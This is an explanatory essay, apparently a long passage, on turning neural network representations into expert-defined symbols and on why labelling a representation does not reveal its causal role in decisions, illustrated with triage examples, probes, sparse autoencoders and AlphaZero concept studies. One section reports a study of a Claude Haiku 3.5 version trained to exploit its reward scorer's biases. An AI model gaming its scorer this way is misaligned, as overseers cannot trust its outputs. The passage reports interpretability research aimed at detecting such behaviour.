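# From learned neural representations to expert-written symbols, and finding what each representation does in a decision

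## The proposal and the two questions it must answer

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the network's layout and how it trains, but they don't choose the intermediate quantities it learns to compute between input and output.

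One proposal for making such systems understandable is to look for these quantities in a trained network, have human experts define them as explicit symbols, and use those symbols to build a second model that people can read and correct. The second model is only worth having if it matches how the network reaches its decisions, so someone also has to find out what each quantity does in those decisions. This is a separate task from naming the quantity, though the two are easy to confuse.

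### Inside a trained network

A hospital might use a neural network to sort patients arriving at its emergency department into urgent and not urgent. The input is a patient record that includes temperature, pulse, blood pressure and age. The network passes these numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to each sum. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer for thousands of past patients and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The last layer gives a score, and the hospital treats any patient above a threshold as urgent. This mapping from situations to actions, here from records to "urgent" or "not urgent", is the system's *policy*.

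The numbers that a layer produces for one patient are its *activations*. If a middle layer has 200 units, every patient becomes a list of 200 numbers, or a point in a space of 200 dimensions, the *activation space*. A *direction* in that space amounts to a fixed recipe for weighting the 200 numbers. Write *a* for the patient's activations and *w* for the direction. Then

*w · a* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀*a*₂₀₀

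gives the patient's position along it. Suppose that for some choice of *w* this sum is high for patients with a fever and low for everyone else. The layer then contains a representation of fever, although nobody asked for one and no single unit need correspond to it. Researchers used to look at units one at a time. They have moved towards directions and more complicated shapes because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person.

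A *representation*, in this loose sense, is any pattern in a network's internal activity that carries information about something. Philosophers tend to use the word more strictly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve it for internal components whose function is to encode information and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The loose sense is more useful at the start of an investigation, because it leaves open whether the network uses its information about fever.

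A *concept* is a property or thing that a person can define and recognise, such as fever or "the door is locked". Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no description for. The difference matters if experts are to define what a network has learned, because they can only define what they can recognise. A *symbol* is an explicit, named variable that stands for a concept and can appear in a rule, formula or program. "Fever", defined as "temperature of 38 °C or more", is a symbol. The direction *w* is not a symbol, even if it tracks fever well, because it has no definition that anyone could look up or dispute.

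It helps to distinguish what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation, which is inside the network, from its content, which is what it represents. Williams (2024) pointed out in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes within a single paper, so a "feature" may be a direction in activation space or a curve in a picture.

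### Symbols by hand, representations by training

Early AI programs worked mostly with symbols and rules that people wrote. Expert systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, reached their conclusions through chains of if-then rules. A doctor could trace a recommendation back through the rules that led to it. A triage system in this style might contain the rule "if systolic blood pressure is below 90, then urgent", which a hospital could change if it disagreed.

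Writing such systems takes a lot of work. According to *Human in the loop learning of interpretable and intuitive representations*, clinicians often define conditions by hand in a "painstaking, iterative process". The rules are also brittle. A fever threshold of 38 °C can miss a feverish patient who took paracetamol an hour ago, so the rule's author has to anticipate such cases.

A network trained on a hundred thousand past cases may learn that a slightly raised temperature together with a slightly fast pulse goes with trouble, a combination nobody thought to write down. But it stores this knowledge as a few thousand weights. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the general pattern in AI, where systems that learn their own representations often outperform systems built on human-designed ones but are inscrutable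 to the people who work with them.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems* why it is hard to train a readable model from the start. A network's error changes smoothly with its weights, so a training algorithm can work out which small adjustment would help. A search through programs has no such guidance, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. They argue that networks have an advantage only in learning, and that after training, conventional software could execute the same computation about as efficiently. Thane Ruthenis (2025) similarly argues in *Research Agenda* that the failure of symbolic methods as a way to learn does not rule out a process that outputs something symbolic.

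The best argument for the proposal is that it lets the network do the learning, then puts what the network learned into a form that people can read. This assumes that what the network learned has a symbolic form of manageable size, and researchers disagree about whether that holds for large general models.

### The steps

For the triage model the work would go roughly like this.

1. Find a representation. Researchers search the middle layer and come across a direction along which some patients lie far out and others do not.
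2. Have an expert define it. An emergency doctor looks at patients from both ends, concludes that the direction tracks fever, and writes down what counts as fever, including the awkward cases.
3. Learn its role in the decision, meaning how the network's choice would change if the representation were different. Researchers push the fever direction up or down while leaving the rest of the layer alone, and record what happens to the score.
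4. Write the symbolic model. The doctor's symbols go into rules, a formula or a program that should reproduce the network's policy, for instance "urgent if systolic blood pressure is below 90, or if there is fever and the patient is under three months old".
5. Check it. If the rules and the network agree on 940 out of 1,000 new patients, the rules have a *fidelity* of 94 per cent. A stricter check changes fever both in the network and in the rules, and compares the effects.

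Researchers should expect to go through the list more than once, because each possible cause of the 60 disagreements would send them back to a different step. The doctor may have set the cutoff for fever in the wrong place, the rules may give fever the wrong role, or the network may rely on something nobody has found yet.

### Who wants which part

People with rather different aims have supported different parts of the proposal. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people need symbols to communicate with an AI system, whether or not the system needs them for its own reasoning. One alternative is for people to learn to understand a network's internal representations, which they call a poor way to design the future. The other is to exchange raw data, such as highlighted regions of an image or recordings of movements, which they think puts an intolerable load on the human once a task has many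 steps and involves explicit knowledge. They conclude that the system should have a symbolic interface in terms its users already understand, whatever goes on inside it. In a hospital, the network would go on sorting patients, and nurses would receive explanations of the results and give advice through a symbolic model beside it.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that symbols a system develops for its own efficiency are inadequate, because there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. In the case they describe most fully, a user supplies the concepts, with examples in which each is present or absent, and a classifier learns to recognise them. A symbolic model then approximates the opaque one from samples of its behaviour. They expect the link between words and data to be noisy and the starting vocabulary to be incomplete, and they want the system to detect when it cannot find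 an explanation in its existing vocabulary.

A forum post, *Reverse engineering using interpretability*, goes further and proposes replacing the network. People or automated tools first describe what every component of a trained model does. Each component is then replaced with a small model trained to imitate a human following that component's description. In a network that recognises cars, one of these small models would take the positions of windows and wheels as input and output the positions of likely cars. The rebuilt model matches the descriptions because it is built from them, and any loss of accuracy shows how much they left out. A reply to the post suggests replacing some of the small models with equations. The result might then look much like old-fashioned symbolic AI, except that a network would have learned it first.

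The post describes a difficulty in choosing the size of the components. A small component can be described exactly enough to preserve performance, as in "this part computes the AND of two inputs", but a thousand such descriptions don't explain what the whole model is doing. Descriptions of large components are easy to follow but hard to get right. An expert who defines symbols for a triage model faces the same choice when deciding between "fever" and "looks septic".

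Tegmark and Omohundro want the end product to be code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. People, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specification while AI tools extracted the algorithm, which leaves little room for an expert to define the internal vocabulary. Ruthenis would skip taking a trained network apart, and hopes for a process that compresses data directly into a symbolic model of the world with no policy attached. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews an older academic tradition of extracting symbolic knowledge from trained predictors. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite-state machines, small diagrams of states and the transitions between them. Mechanistic interpretability as a whole has a similar aim,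 which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering networks into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

### What it stands for, and what the system does with it

Kambhampati and colleagues worry mostly about vocabulary, while the forum post focuses mostly on function. These concerns reflect two questions about any representation: what it stands for and what the system does with it.

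For the fever direction, the question of meaning is which patients have a high *w · a*, and the answer depends on the layers before the representation. The question of use is how the score would change if *w · a* were different and the rest of the layer stayed the same, which depends on the layers after it. Since different layers determine the two answers, there is no general reason to expect one to provide the other. In a comment under Williams's post, a reader makes a related distinction between features found through their local statistics and features found through their impact on the whole computation.

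A simplified triage model shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose its middle layer has only two units, one holding the patient's temperature in degrees above 37 and the other holding the pulse in beats per minute above 80. The last layer classifies a patient as urgent when the pulse unit exceeds 30, and gives the temperature unit a weight of zero. Anyone could read fever perfectly from the middle layer, and an expert would immediately label the temperature unit correctly, but changing that unit would never alter a decision.

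Past records would not reveal this. Fever raises the pulse, so feverish patients come out as urgent more often than others. A doctor with the label and the records could write "if high fever, then urgent" in good faith and find that the rule agrees with the network most of the time. But if a feverish patient takes beta-blockers, which are drugs that hold the pulse down, the network outputs "not urgent" while the rule gives "urgent". For this patient, the readable model hides a dangerous fault in the network that the hospital would want to see.

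A good label may even make this mistake more likely. Someone who knows how fever should affect triage, as doctors do, will be tempted to assume that the network uses it the same way instead of measuring its role. The result would be a description of sensible triage presented as a description of the network.

Researchers can also know what a representation does in a decision without knowing what it stands for. For example, they might find that removing a direction changes a tenth of the model's "urgent" classifications to "non-urgent", but have no symbol to write down for it.

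In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a finer breakdown, drawn from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. An internal state can carry information. That information can be useful, meaning it bears on the system's goals, and it can be in a usable format, such as one that a simple weighted sum can read out. Finally, the system may or may not use the state, depending on whether the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream. In one of their examples, information about the texture of a maze's walls does not help a rat in search of food, but may become useful once the rat looks for a place to climb out. The temperature unit carries information that is relevant to triage and trivially easy to read, but the system does not use it. Baker and colleagues explicitly allow for such states, and say that people differ over whether to call them representations.

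Their review also suggests that the question of meaning is harder than it looks. If carrying information were enough, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture all at once. The fever direction has the same problem, because it may track infection, or the fact that a nurse took the temperature twice, just as well as it tracks temperature. Choosing between these labels may require looking at how the later layers use the direction, in which case the question of meaning is not fully separate from the question of use.

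### Ramsey's demand

Philosophers of mind have long argued about a version of this. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey separated the question of what gives a representation its content from the question of what makes a state function as a representation at all. He called answering the second question the job description challenge, which Ward (2026) sets out in detail in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Anyone who claims that a state is a representation must explain, in computational or causal terms, how the system uses it, and the state's content must be "in some way pertinent to how it is used". For Ramsey, a reliable response to something is not enough. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody concludes that its job is to represent them. He regards such detectors as relay switches. The temperature unit in the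 two-unit model would not even be a relay, because its response has no further effect.

Ward cites several philosophers who think Ramsey dismissed detectors too quickly, including Robert Rupert, who defends detectors embedded in a cognitive system as genuine representations. But the idea that carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation has carried over into work on AI. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) says, in terms of Shannon's measure of information, that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable in its environment and still have no state that functions as a representation of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) offers a test with three conditions. The state must carry information about a thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, and exploiting it must be what enables the system's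 robust behaviour towards that thing.

Ward studies internal states that shape what a system does instead of describing how the world is, and calls them directive. Ward counts a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours; a state that always sets off the same behaviour is a mere trigger. An expert-led search could easily mislabel directive states. For example, a direction in a late layer of the triage network might simply push the score upwards. It would correlate with severe illness, because severe illness is mostly what sets it off, and a doctor who saw the highest-scoring patients would call it "severity". The label "move this patient up the queue" would be more accurate, but the doctor couldn't tell that from the list of patients, which would be the same in either case.

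The proposal can leave the dispute over the word "representation" unsettled, but in one respect it needs more than Ramsey asked for. He wants to know whether a state does a representational job in the system. Someone writing rules also has to know what that job is and how much the state matters for different patients. For example, they have to know whether fever adds the same amount to every patient's score or changes it only for infants.

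## Finding concepts in a trained network and having experts define them

Researchers can start a search for concepts from an expert's list or from the network. A doctor can list the concepts that matter in triage, such as fever, dehydration and confusion, and researchers can look for each one in the activations, but this only finds concepts the doctor thought of. Alternatively, an algorithm can split the activations into components without a list, and someone names the components afterwards. This can find concepts nobody expected, but it may leave people with thousands of components to name.

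### Starting from the expert's list

The usual tool is a linear *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one concept from a network's activations. To build one for fever, a doctor marks a few hundred past patients as feverish or not, and researchers record the middle layer's 200 activations for each of them. The probe gives the probability of fever as

*p* = σ(*w · a* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

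The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the triage network alone and adjusts only the 200 weights in *w* and the offset *b*, so as to minimise the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for patients the doctor marked as feverish and 0 for everyone else. The finished *w* is a fever direction.

A cruder method requires no training. Researchers average the network's activations for the feverish patients, average those for the others, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. People have found directions for emotions in language models in much the same way. But this direction reflects everything that distinguishes the two groups, so if most of the feverish patients were children, it will partly track age. A probe can learn to ignore age, but only if its examples include feverish adults and children without a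 fever.

The main advantage of starting from the expert is that the doctor decides what counts as fever before anyone looks inside the network. The probe's accuracy on new patients then shows how well the activations match that definition.

Human concepts can appear in a network even when nobody trained it on them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess purely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its activations.

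Experts' concepts can fit some layers of a network much better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. If half of the test positions contain a concept, guessing gets 50 per cent. The deeper layers are closer to the choice of move, so the experts' vocabulary may fit worst in the part of the network that a readable model of the policy most needs to describe. Alternatively, the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that these methods couldn't read.

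Even a highly accurate probe can read information that the network never uses, as with the temperature unit in the two-unit triage model.

### Letting an algorithm propose components

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of many components, with few of them active at once. For the 200-unit layer it might have 2,000 components. It computes the strength of each one, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

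*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*₂ is a direction in activation space, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of component *i* for this patient. Training minimises the average over many patients of

*L* = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The squared distance penalises bad reconstructions, the sum penalises using many components, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of *W*₂ usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the sum by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, without using fewer components. Some versions drop the sum and keep only the *k* strongest components.

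This method needs no labels and can find concepts that no doctor would have listed. But its loss doesn't take the triage decision into account. Components are learned because they help reconstruct the activations, so a concept that matters a great deal for a few patients may not get its own component.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a gap of this kind when they studied a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to indulge the supposed biases of the program that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a component for chocolate in recipes, but they found none for exploiting the scorer's biases. An expert who defined symbols from those components would have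 described the separate habits but missed what connected them.

### Whether two searches find the same concepts

Suppose a doctor spends months defining an autoencoder's 2,000 components, and the autoencoder is then retrained on the same data from a different random starting point. The second run can produce very different components, according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026). Changing what seems to be the same concept in both versions would then change the network's activity in different ways.

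Squires and Ravikumar give conditions under which this can't happen. In the case closest to sparse autoencoders, activations are weighted sums of concept directions, *a* = *Gc*, where the columns of *G* are the directions and *c* lists how strongly each concept is present. At most *s* concepts are present for any one patient. Suppose every set of 2*s* columns of *G* is linearly independent, meaning no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Then the data determine the concepts uniquely, apart from order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar derive this classic result from a more general theorem.

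The number 2*s* comes from comparing two lists of concepts, *c* and *c*′, that produce the same activations, so that *G*(*c* − *c*′) = 0. Each list has at most *s* non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2*s*. A weighted sum of independent columns is zero only when all the weights are zero, so *c* and *c*′ must be the same list. This argument assumes *G* is known. When *G* is unknown, the proof also needs an argument about the subspaces that groups of *s* concepts span.

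The guarantee fails if more than 100 concepts are present for one patient, because no more than 200 directions can be independent in a space of 200 dimensions. The proof also assumes unlimited data in which every combination of up to *s* concepts can occur. Hospital records wouldn't satisfy this if two symptoms always appeared together.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the independence condition, so they lack the guarantee, but researchers can check whether a trained one meets the condition. A sensible precaution would be to train several and give the doctor only the components that recur across them.

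Squires and Ravikumar also cover a method that replaces sparsity with the assumption that concepts vary independently. It gives a unique answer if the mixture is linear and loses no information, and at most one concept follows a bell curve. The method suits triage poorly because fever raises the pulse, so the two don't vary independently. Under either assumption, a unique answer means that everyone would find the same components, but a doctor might not recognise them.

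### Naming the components

The simplest way to name a component is to show an expert the cases that activate it most strongly, as in the triage example. This is slow, so researchers often give the same cases to a language model and ask it for a label. A language model can label thousands of components, but the labels then come from another system that nobody fully understands. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) make this objection to labels from models that handle both images and text.

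Concept Induction uses an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of categories and the relations between them. It treats images that strongly activate a unit as positive examples and those that barely activate it as negative ones. A program searches for a logical expression that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. For the triage network, this might produce "temperature above 38 °C and age under five". This label is already close to a symbol because every term in it has a definition.

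Dalal and colleagues applied this to image classifiers trained on five agricultural datasets. They measured properties such as edges and textures in image patches, put the measurements into the ontology, and searched for expressions at three depths in each of four network designs. They then tested on new images whether a unit was more active when the property was present, and by how much. Only 13,164 (27.4 per cent) of the 48,013 pairings of a unit with a property passed. The pass rate averaged 40.2 per cent in the middle layers and 12.0 per cent in the deep ones.

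Almost three quarters of the candidate labels therefore failed on new images, which is a good reason not to accept labels based only on the examples that suggested them. The low rate in deep layers resembles the pattern that Lomasov and colleagues found in chess, though texture terms suit the middle layers of an image network and may just be wrong for the last ones. Choosing an ontology also involves a trade-off, because a texture measurement has an exact mathematical definition but an agronomist would rather write rules about leaf rust.

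Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained a model to describe activations in ordinary language. Their *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both starting as copies of the language model under study. One part, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short text *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

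‖*a* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries from another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. This kept the descriptions readable, but they start from one model's guesses about another. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two parts do not seem to have developed a private code.

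The most useful results came in cases where nobody would have known what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language well before anything in the question indicated it. So the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them.

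But the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than isolated ones. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each activation.

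A description of this kind applies to one activation on one input, but a symbol has to apply across patients, so the description is best treated as a suggestion for a symbol. If descriptions of several patients' activations mentioned dehydration, a doctor could define dehydration and mark which patients have it, and researchers could then train a probe on those labels.

### Concepts that have no word

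These ways of naming all assume that somebody already has a suitable concept. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers picked positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The differences in their choices therefore probably involved things the program had learned late in training.

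For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines that it had rated clearly worse. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, since a choice between those might be arbitrary. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* moves of a rejected one. The concept is a direction *v* that solves

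minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v · z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v · z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping this sum small makes most entries zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise a direction of all zeros would satisfy it. A solution represents something the preferred line has more of than the rejected line at every step, such as space for White's pieces. For plans meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, to rule out directions that fitted one comparison by chance.

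Most of the resulting directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them by testing whether each concept was *teachable*. For each concept, they collected other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

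To filter for *novelty*, the researchers passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between human grandmasters through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a concept only if, for any number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

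Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles without help, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
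| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero included training on random positions, which would reveal such a general effect. The grandmaster study had no comparable control. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero lines would have made the result much more convincing.

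One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn has advanced, but lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

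Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the puzzles for this concept had in common, but warned that their explanation might not capture it fully. They also graphed how the concept related to ones with established names, and the graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. So the players may have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could define precisely enough to write as a rule.

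### Coining new words

Schut and colleagues note that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because the words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, one of Schut's co-authors, argue that people and machines divide the world up differently, and that we need new words both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

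As a demonstration, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. Including the word in a request controlled the length of the answer, and another new word made answers more varied. In follow-up work from the same year, Kim and colleagues asked models to explain such words in ordinary language. They checked each explanation by using it in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect.

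These experiments mostly taught human concepts to machines, but expert-written symbols require teaching machine concepts to people. A hospital's doctors could coin a word for "slightly warm with a slightly fast pulse, in the way that goes with trouble" and define it through measurements and a set of agreed examples. Doctors already do this when they name a syndrome before anyone understands its cause. The definition is necessary because a word attached only to a direction in a network would not really be a symbol.

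### Telling whether a label is any good

One check on a proposed concept is whether experts would divide things up the same way. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, turned this into a score with help from specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine. It applies to parts of the input, such as groups of pixels or words, and so tests whether a method picks out the right things, not whether it gives them the right names. For surgical images, a proposed group *g* receives the score

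max over *g*\* of |*g* ∩ *g*\*| / |*g* ∪ *g*\*|

where each *g*\* is an organ that surgeons outlined. A perfect match scores 1. The benchmark averages the scores of the groups that cover each pixel, then averages over all pixels.

Existing methods did badly. On images of gallbladder surgery, the best segmentation method scored 0.37, and CRAFT, which derives concepts from a network's activations, scored 0.03. Treating the whole image as a single group scored higher, at 0.47, even though it identifies no anatomy, so a middling score on this benchmark does not mean much. For chest X-rays, the outlines treated as expert annotations came from another neural network, because Jin and colleagues could not find a dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. They also left open what to do when experts disagree.

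A label can be wrong in ways that no overall score would reveal. The most common problem is probably that the component is also active for other things. Suppose the 100 patients with the highest activations all have a fever, so the doctor labels the component "fever". Among the next 900, perhaps only 300 have a fever, and the others are dehydrated or in pain. A doctor who saw only the top 100 would miss this. The doctor should therefore see patients from the whole range of activations, and researchers should count both how many patients with high activations have a fever and how many patients with a fever have high activations.

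A component may also respond to a confound, something that tends to accompany the concept. Dalal and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised horses from a watermark on the photographs, and networks that could identify almost perfectly which hospital had taken a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital's identity influenced the networks' diagnoses. An expert who looked only at typical images might have labelled such components "horse" and "pneumonia" without noticing the confound.

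Researchers need cases in which the concept and its usual companion don't appear together, such as horses without watermarks, because more data of the same kind will contain the same confound. Lomasov and colleagues built such a set for chess, with 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. If a reading of "knight outpost" depends on familiar opening patterns, it should be less accurate on these positions.

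Sparse autoencoders can also split one concept into several components, and their loss function encourages this. Suppose fever and childhood are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1, and a feverish child has one unit of both. Representing this patient with two separate components adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single component for "feverish child", pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √2, so it adds about 1.41. If the autoencoder has enough components, training may therefore produce one for feverish children and another for feverish adults, with none for fever in general. A doctor may name both correctly without noticing that they are parts of the same concept. Researchers who then removed only one of them would underestimate how much the network relies on fever.

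## Why a correct label does not show what a concept does

In the two-unit triage model, anyone could read the patient's temperature from a unit that had no effect on the decision. Better probes would not have exposed the problem, and a toy network small enough to check by hand shows why. It receives two facts about each patient, chest pain (*C*) and fever (*F*), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It has three hidden units and computes a score from them:

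*h*₁ = *C*, *h*₂ = *F*, *h*₃ = *C*

score = *h*₁ + *h*₃ − 0.5

A positive score means urgent.

| Chest pain | Fever | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | not urgent |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | not urgent |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | urgent |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | urgent |

A probe for fever can simply copy *h*₂, and it will be right for every patient. But fever never changes the decision.

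Now suppose a second network had the same hidden units but computed its score as *h*₂ − 0.5, so that fever alone decided who is urgent. A probe uses only the hidden units, so any probe would perform identically on both networks. Even a better probe could not distinguish the network that ignores fever from the one that relies only on fever, because they differ only in how they compute the score from the hidden units.

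A probe can even seem to detect fever in a unit that does not encode it. In a group of 100 patients, 40 might have both chest pain and fever, 40 neither, 10 only chest pain and 10 only fever. A probe given only *h*₁, which encodes only chest pain, would then predict fever with 80 per cent accuracy. Barez and colleagues note that an accurate probe can mislead because of such correlations, or because it is flexible enough to fit noise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) offers a check for flexible probes. Researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising them, and measure how much more accurate it is on the real labels. A fever probe could pass this check even if the network never uses fever in its decisions.

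### Information that training never required

Training readily produces units like *h*₂. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe of the resulting network could still tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was 82.9 per cent.

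Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training data. They also tried an artificial task, in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. This letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance, and more easily in larger networks.

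In these experiments, a concept could still be found after it was made useless. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead removed everything that linear probes could detect about a grammatical property from BERT, a language model that predicts words, and measured how well BERT still predicted them. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

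| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. The probe for grammatical relations was the least accurate, and removing that information did the most damage. That result is hard to interpret because the removal took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and damage across six properties, but six is too few to establish much. The phrase result alone shows that a network does not necessarily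 use information that a probe can read.

A concept's role can depend on the task. Phrase boundaries had no role in the test above, where the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point.

### A test on medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues studied the problem in triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), using 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available language model, wrote a recommendation for each case, and a program searched the text for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

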